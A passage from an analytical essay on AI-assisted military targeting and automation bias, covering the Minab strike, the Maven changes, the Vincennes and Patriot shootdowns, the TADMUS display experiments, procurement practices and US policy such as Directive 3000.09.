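No court has ruled on the strike, but the UN mission found grounds to believe that it was a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Because anyone could easily have identified the school, it is especially hard for the United States to show that it met this duty. A finding about individual officers would depend on what each of them knew.

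### More AI checking at Central Command

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the findings to be published. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven by the command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its rules for refreshing old records before a strike.

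There is a good case for these changes. At Minab, the information that contradicted the target record was public, and software can search maps, business listings and recent images for thousands of sites without getting tired. The changes also deal with the odd order of the earlier checks, because software can now look for changes at a site before anyone becomes suspicious. Web pages and new photographs do not come from the target database, so they can reveal errors that another approver could not find by reading the old entry.

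A specific flag is also easier to act on than a general warning. In an invented example, 800 of the 1,000 records on a target list carry a warning about their age, and five of those 800 sites are really schools or clinics. Staff who follow up every warning have to check 160 records for each mistake they find. If an AI check catches four of the five and raises 50 false alarms, staff have to check 54 records, or about 14 for each mistake. Commanders in a hurry would have much less excuse for skipping 54 records than for skipping 800.

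In the same example, the fifth mistake is among the 946 targets that the software has not flagged. Reviewers may treat those targets as cleared and look at them less carefully than before, which would be an omission error. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". The new checks could increase that risk because they will usually work.

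The accuracy of the new checks is also uncertain. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as poor weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures do not show that the new checks fail, because they are old for this technology and recognising a camouflaged vehicle is a different task from noticing that a business directory lists a school. But the military has published nothing to show how well the checks work. A village clinic with no web page would be harder to find than the school in Minab, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a school on a public map.

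Maven also cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building and an analyst removes it from one strike list, the old classification stays in the record until someone changes it by hand. Another planner could find the same entry a year later, as happened after the analyst's note in 2019. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials are still worried about this. Linking the databases and correcting the entries would be slower and less impressive than adding AI features, but it would remove the error for every later user.

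A better warning also cannot help much if commanders can bypass it. According to CNN's sources, the system had already given a correct warning, and senior officers decided not to wait. A rule that blocks a strike until someone has looked at a recent image would address that problem more directly, though it would mean losing some real targets. The published descriptions of the tightened procedures do not make clear whether a commander can still override them.

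Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it only copied existing tasks. He wants militaries to ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm, and the changes to Maven partly provide this. But someone has to investigate what these tools flag. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. According to CNN's July report, Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian harm specialists from ten to one full-time employee before the war began.

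## Measures to improve operators' decisions

After the Minab strike, Central Command added checks to Maven that use web pages and recent images. Militaries can also add another reviewer, improve the display, train operators more or adopt a stricter rule. How much any of these measures helps depends largely on whether it brings in data the system did not already have.

### What a second check catches

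In a made-up example, a system labels 1,000 tracks and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer with independent data, such as a flight schedule or a separate sensor, misses 10% of the errors, or two labels. A reviewer who sees only the data that caused the errors misses 90%, or 18 labels. The log will show in both cases that a person reviewed every track.

Extra reviewers add little if they all use the same data, so independent data matter much more than simply having a person check. Even if each extra reviewer judged separately and caught a tenth of the remaining errors, it would take 22 of them to match the one reviewer with independent data (20 × 0.9²² ≈ 2). In practice they would do worse, because a wrong label that looks right to one reviewer will tend to look right to the others.

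### Displays and the TADMUS experiments

The US Navy responded to the Vincennes shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its early simulator tests reproduced several of the Vincennes crew's apparent mistakes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track despite new information. Such errors can evidently occur without real combat.

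The researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the two people most involved in deciding whether to fire. It mostly rearranged data the ship already had. One panel plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so that an officer did not have to remember what the aircraft had been doing. A refined version put an arrow beside the altitude to show whether it was rising or falling, and gave the age of each alert instead of the clock time.

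Eight expert teams tried an earlier version in simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks. Each team ran two missions with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in an order that varied between teams. At set times the researchers asked which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a mission, though not near the end. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing sensor data to each other by voice.

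These results show better awareness and quicker defence, but Morrison and colleagues don't report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft. They base their argument that the display would prevent such mistakes on the officers' ratings of it. They also tested all the panels together, so the experiment can't show whether the altitude plot, or any other single feature, caused the improvements.

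A display like this would probably have helped the crew of Vincennes, whose system held the correct altitude. It would have done little for the Patriot crews who saw a missile that did not exist, because it would have plotted the false missile's descent as clearly as a real one's. Showing the source of each indication might have helped them more, but only if they knew that neighbouring radars could produce the same false track.

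### Explanations and confidence scores

Another TADMUS panel explained the system's assessment of a track by listing the evidence for and against it, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept it. For instance, to treat an aircraft as a threat, the officer might have to assume that it was armed, and could send a friendly aircraft to check. Officers rated this panel as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but observers mostly saw them using the quicker displays.

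An explanation can also make a wrong label more convincing. If software explained the false missile track of 2003 by listing its speed, course, launch point and predicted impact point, the crew would see four reasons to believe in the missile, all calculated from the same false radar returns. A better design would group the reasons by source, so that four items from one radar appeared as one piece of evidence.

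The evidence on confidence scores is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found more automation bias when users were not told how confident an aid was in each case, which is a good argument for telling them. But the West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when researchers described the adviser as well tested, although the advice was no more accurate. An inflated confidence score could easily cause the same unwarranted reliance.

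Scores from machine-learning systems are especially hard to interpret outside the conditions the systems were trained in. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a US policy group, warns that a targeting model trained in one region can give wrong results with high confidence scores in another. Its example is Maven's image recognition, which was trained mainly on Middle Eastern data and was of little use for watching refugees in Ukraine until developers added images from there. An operator would need to know whether a score came from tests in similar conditions, which a percentage alone does not show.

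The TADMUS researchers had tried a row of coloured squares, similar to a confidence score, that showed how closely a track matched known threats. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, and the researchers dropped it.

### Training and experience

Explaining automation errors to the students in Skitka's study only partly reduced their mistakes. A weapons crew therefore needs practice on cases where the system is wrong, as well as a warning about such errors.

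Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training, but did not make the training much longer and still moved people out of hands-on jobs before they became fully proficient. He argues that drills make operators "brittle" like software, able to handle familiar situations but not strange ones. He recommends repeated practice on hard cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the system.

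Hawley also thinks people are very bad at supervising automation for long periods. General Vane described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If Hawley is right, training can improve what operators do once they suspect something, but will do less to keep them alert through an uneventful day. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adds that people who supervise a process instead of controlling it tend to lose their grasp of the situation and their skills. A single course is therefore unlikely to be enough.

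The TADMUS programme also developed training for whole teams. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that earlier experiments had found benefits from the training and from the display separately. They then condensed the training from about 12½ hours to 5½. It included a replay of a simulated mission, in which all six team members saw what the captain's display had shown and worked out where they had gone wrong. This could have helped on Vincennes, where the people calling out altitudes may not have known what the captain could see.

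Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. They had already run five teams with the display alone but planned no group with the training alone. Even a clear success would therefore not have shown how well the training worked on ordinary consoles.

### Automatic modes on Patriot and Aegis

A military can also limit when a system may identify targets or fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities, but the Army and the Navy have used them differently.

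| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode | Several settings that a crew can switch on separately or together |
| Automatic firing | Available | Available |
| Official preference | Automatic engagement by default, in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people |
| Training | Rote drills before 2003 | A 1991 manual warns that IFF may fail |
| Staffing | Two soldiers in the control station, under a battalion command centre | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even in an automatic mode |

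Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that neither approach removes the risk. The contrast is useful, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show how that crew had trained. The track of Flight 655 was labelled "unknown assumed enemy", although Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft.

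The Army also had a better reason than the Navy to prefer automatic mode, because Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave much less time to respond than most aircraft. The Navy's larger teams protect a ship only if their members have different information. On Vincennes, several people supported the same false report. A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the crew of Gettysburg made its own identification and shot down a friendly jet.

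Aegis has the advantage of separate settings, so a crew can let the software query aircraft by IFF while people control identification and firing. Hawley and colleagues distinguish between sharing control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trading it, in which one hands the task to the other. Switching Patriot to automatic mode for a ballistic missile trades control, and Hawley objects that operators then have few ways to influence what happens.

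Strict limits on firing can also stop a battery from intercepting real threats. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles at friendly aircraft or any other target. He considers it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

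### Whether procurement builds in the errors

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that many of these weaknesses arise years before a crew sees the equipment. US military software has typically been developed under a "waterfall" model. Officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Crews then have to cope with confusing displays and known faults in the field.

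The Aegis system on the Vincennes had no indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main Aegis contractor, had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Jaffe recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, and says that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours. About 20 years after his request, the TADMUS researchers added an arrow showing the altitude trend.

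Ding also cites a report by congressional auditors, which was published three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews conducted before it. The auditors found that crews in Aegis tests could work out roughly when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what type it would be. Hindsight can't have influenced those interviews, so this is stronger evidence than most criticism made after a disaster.

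Another of his cases is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten of its sailors. Its touch-screen steering system had confused the crew about which station controlled the ship. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in how people use equipment. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

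Ding tests his argument against two older theories. According to normal accident theory, some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. According to the theory of high-reliability organisations, experienced staff and a strong safety culture can keep even such systems safe. He accepts that both theories explain part of each case. The McCain's crew, for example, was exhausted and poorly trained on the steering system. But he thinks explanations based on either theory start too late, after the important design decisions.

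He is probably right that design made these errors more likely, but design explains much less about why a particular crew made them. On the Vincennes, two operators read the altitude correctly from the same system and broadcast it, while the air warfare officer did not look at the readout in front of him. In Iraq, two Patriot batteries had screens that showed a friendly F/A-18 as a missile, and only one battery fired. The design can account for what appeared on both screens, but the difference in outcome came from the time each crew had, the threat it thought it faced and how the launchers were set.

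The Army's own choices also mattered. After the contractor delivered the system, the Army shortened Patriot training and came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley supports Ding's account of procurement, writing that most serious evaluation happens when development is nearly complete. However, Ding draws heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, so this is not independent confirmation.

The choice of cases also limits the argument. Ding examines three accidents involving waterfall software and one success with the alternative, in which developers build in short cycles and consult users throughout. The success was the Air Force Kessel Run unit's planning tool, which scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, engineers fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that a failure would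 have had different consequences from a weapons accident. If most military software followed the waterfall model, that model alone cannot explain why some systems had accidents and others did not. A better test would compare accident rates between similar systems whose developers consulted operators early and those whose developers consulted them late.

Consulting operators earlier is still worth trying, because a feature such as an arrow is easier to add before the display is built. But an Aegis engineer with combat experience did ask for the right feature, and his managers overruled him. Operators would therefore need some power to delay a design, as well as a chance to comment on it.

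### US rules on human judgement

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense, a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The weapon must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions, and its users must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense.

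Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the revision for leaving the standard as ambiguous as before. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US government defended the ambiguity in 2016 by saying that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. This is sensible, because a gun shooting at incoming missiles and a strike on a building need different rules. But a standard that varies with circumstances gives designers little guidance about what to put on the operator's screen.

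The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets fairly general requirements for operator interfaces. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, get feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Good feedback on status might have saved Lieutenant White, if it had reminded the tactical director that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The directive does not explicitly require that operators see how old the data behind a target are, which sensor they came from, or whether two reports share a source, so a system could meet the interface requirements while showing its operator only a label for the target.

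The directive also applies to weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear how its categories cover AI that plans operations or recommends actions to commanders. The error at Minab was in a target record long before anyone launched a missile, so a rule about the missile's autonomy would not have exposed it.

These rules may be changing. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum with the same aim gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security. The review could make the requirements for operators more specific, but the memorandum's stated purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

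Hawley's experience suggests that the wording of a requirement may achieve little on its own. For about 20 years, American air defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", a phrase nobody clearly defined. He says officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

ARI proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and the law would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task is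 rather different from monitoring a crowded radar screen.

The proposal would make autonomous firing an exception that someone has to justify, but it offers weak protection against the errors in the cases above. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute by the better-supported estimate, the Iranian operator took 43 seconds, and the Israeli officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, all longer than the five-second minimum. A minimum might have mattered in the F/A-18 shootdown, where a launcher apparently fired as soon as it was ready, but the law would probably exempt a Patriot battery facing a ballistic missile.

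ARI's argument also suggests that five seconds is too short, because ARI says an operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. ARI describes the minimum time as necessary but not sufficient for judgement. It says operators also need training and a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, but the proposed law would set a numerical requirement only for the time.

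ARI's other proposal would provide more information by requiring the Pentagon to obtain, before awarding a contract, a document listing the data a model was trained on, its known failures and the uses for which it was unsuitable. Some of Ding's design questions would then have to be addressed earlier. However, the document would describe the system in general, and a crew could not use it to determine whether a particular track on the screen was false.

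The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on the wider subject of AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

### The cost of checking

The main objection to all these measures is that checking takes time and attention, and people can also die when a defence is too slow. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error in the software, not a cautious crew, but the deaths show how many people one missed missile can kill. Hawley criticises automatic mode but thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles arrive at once, because people who insist on approving each step could be overwhelmed.

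Even a good reviewer creates extra work. If the reviewer with independent data in the opening example correctly challenges 18 wrong labels but also queries 5% of the 980 correct ones, the reviewer raises 67 queries. At 30 seconds each, these take about 34 minutes, which fits easily into a day of routine patrols but not into a ten-minute attack.

Whether a pause for checking saves more lives than it loses depends on how many people are aboard the aircraft it protects. Suppose that a battery faces ten real missiles and would otherwise fire at two harmless aircraft, and that the pause prevents 90% of the wrong shots but lets 2% of the missiles through. On average, the pause saves 1.8 aircraft and lets 0.2 missiles through. If each of those missiles kills 28 people, the pause leads to 5.6 deaths. It prevents 3.6 deaths if the aircraft are two-seat jets, and about 317 if they are airliners carrying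 176 people each. This is a good reason to set the firing mode by the current traffic instead of keeping one default for a whole war. Closing the airspace to airliners would change the calculation more than any display could.

The objection is weaker against better displays than against extra approvals. With more information on their screens, the TADMUS teams no longer had to ask each other for it, so they spoke less and defended themselves sooner. Reading an arrow beside an altitude takes less time than comparing two numbers. However, the officers found the text-heavy panels harder to use, so adding every available fact would probably slow them down.

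Crews can also do much of the checking before they have to decide whether to fire. An air defence unit can load the codes that friendly aircraft will use, test its connection to headquarters and confirm that its radar is aligned with north. Before the carrier's jets took off, Gettysburg's watch could have learned when the jets were due back. An officer who knew that would have needed only a moment to consider whether two approaching tracks were the jets.
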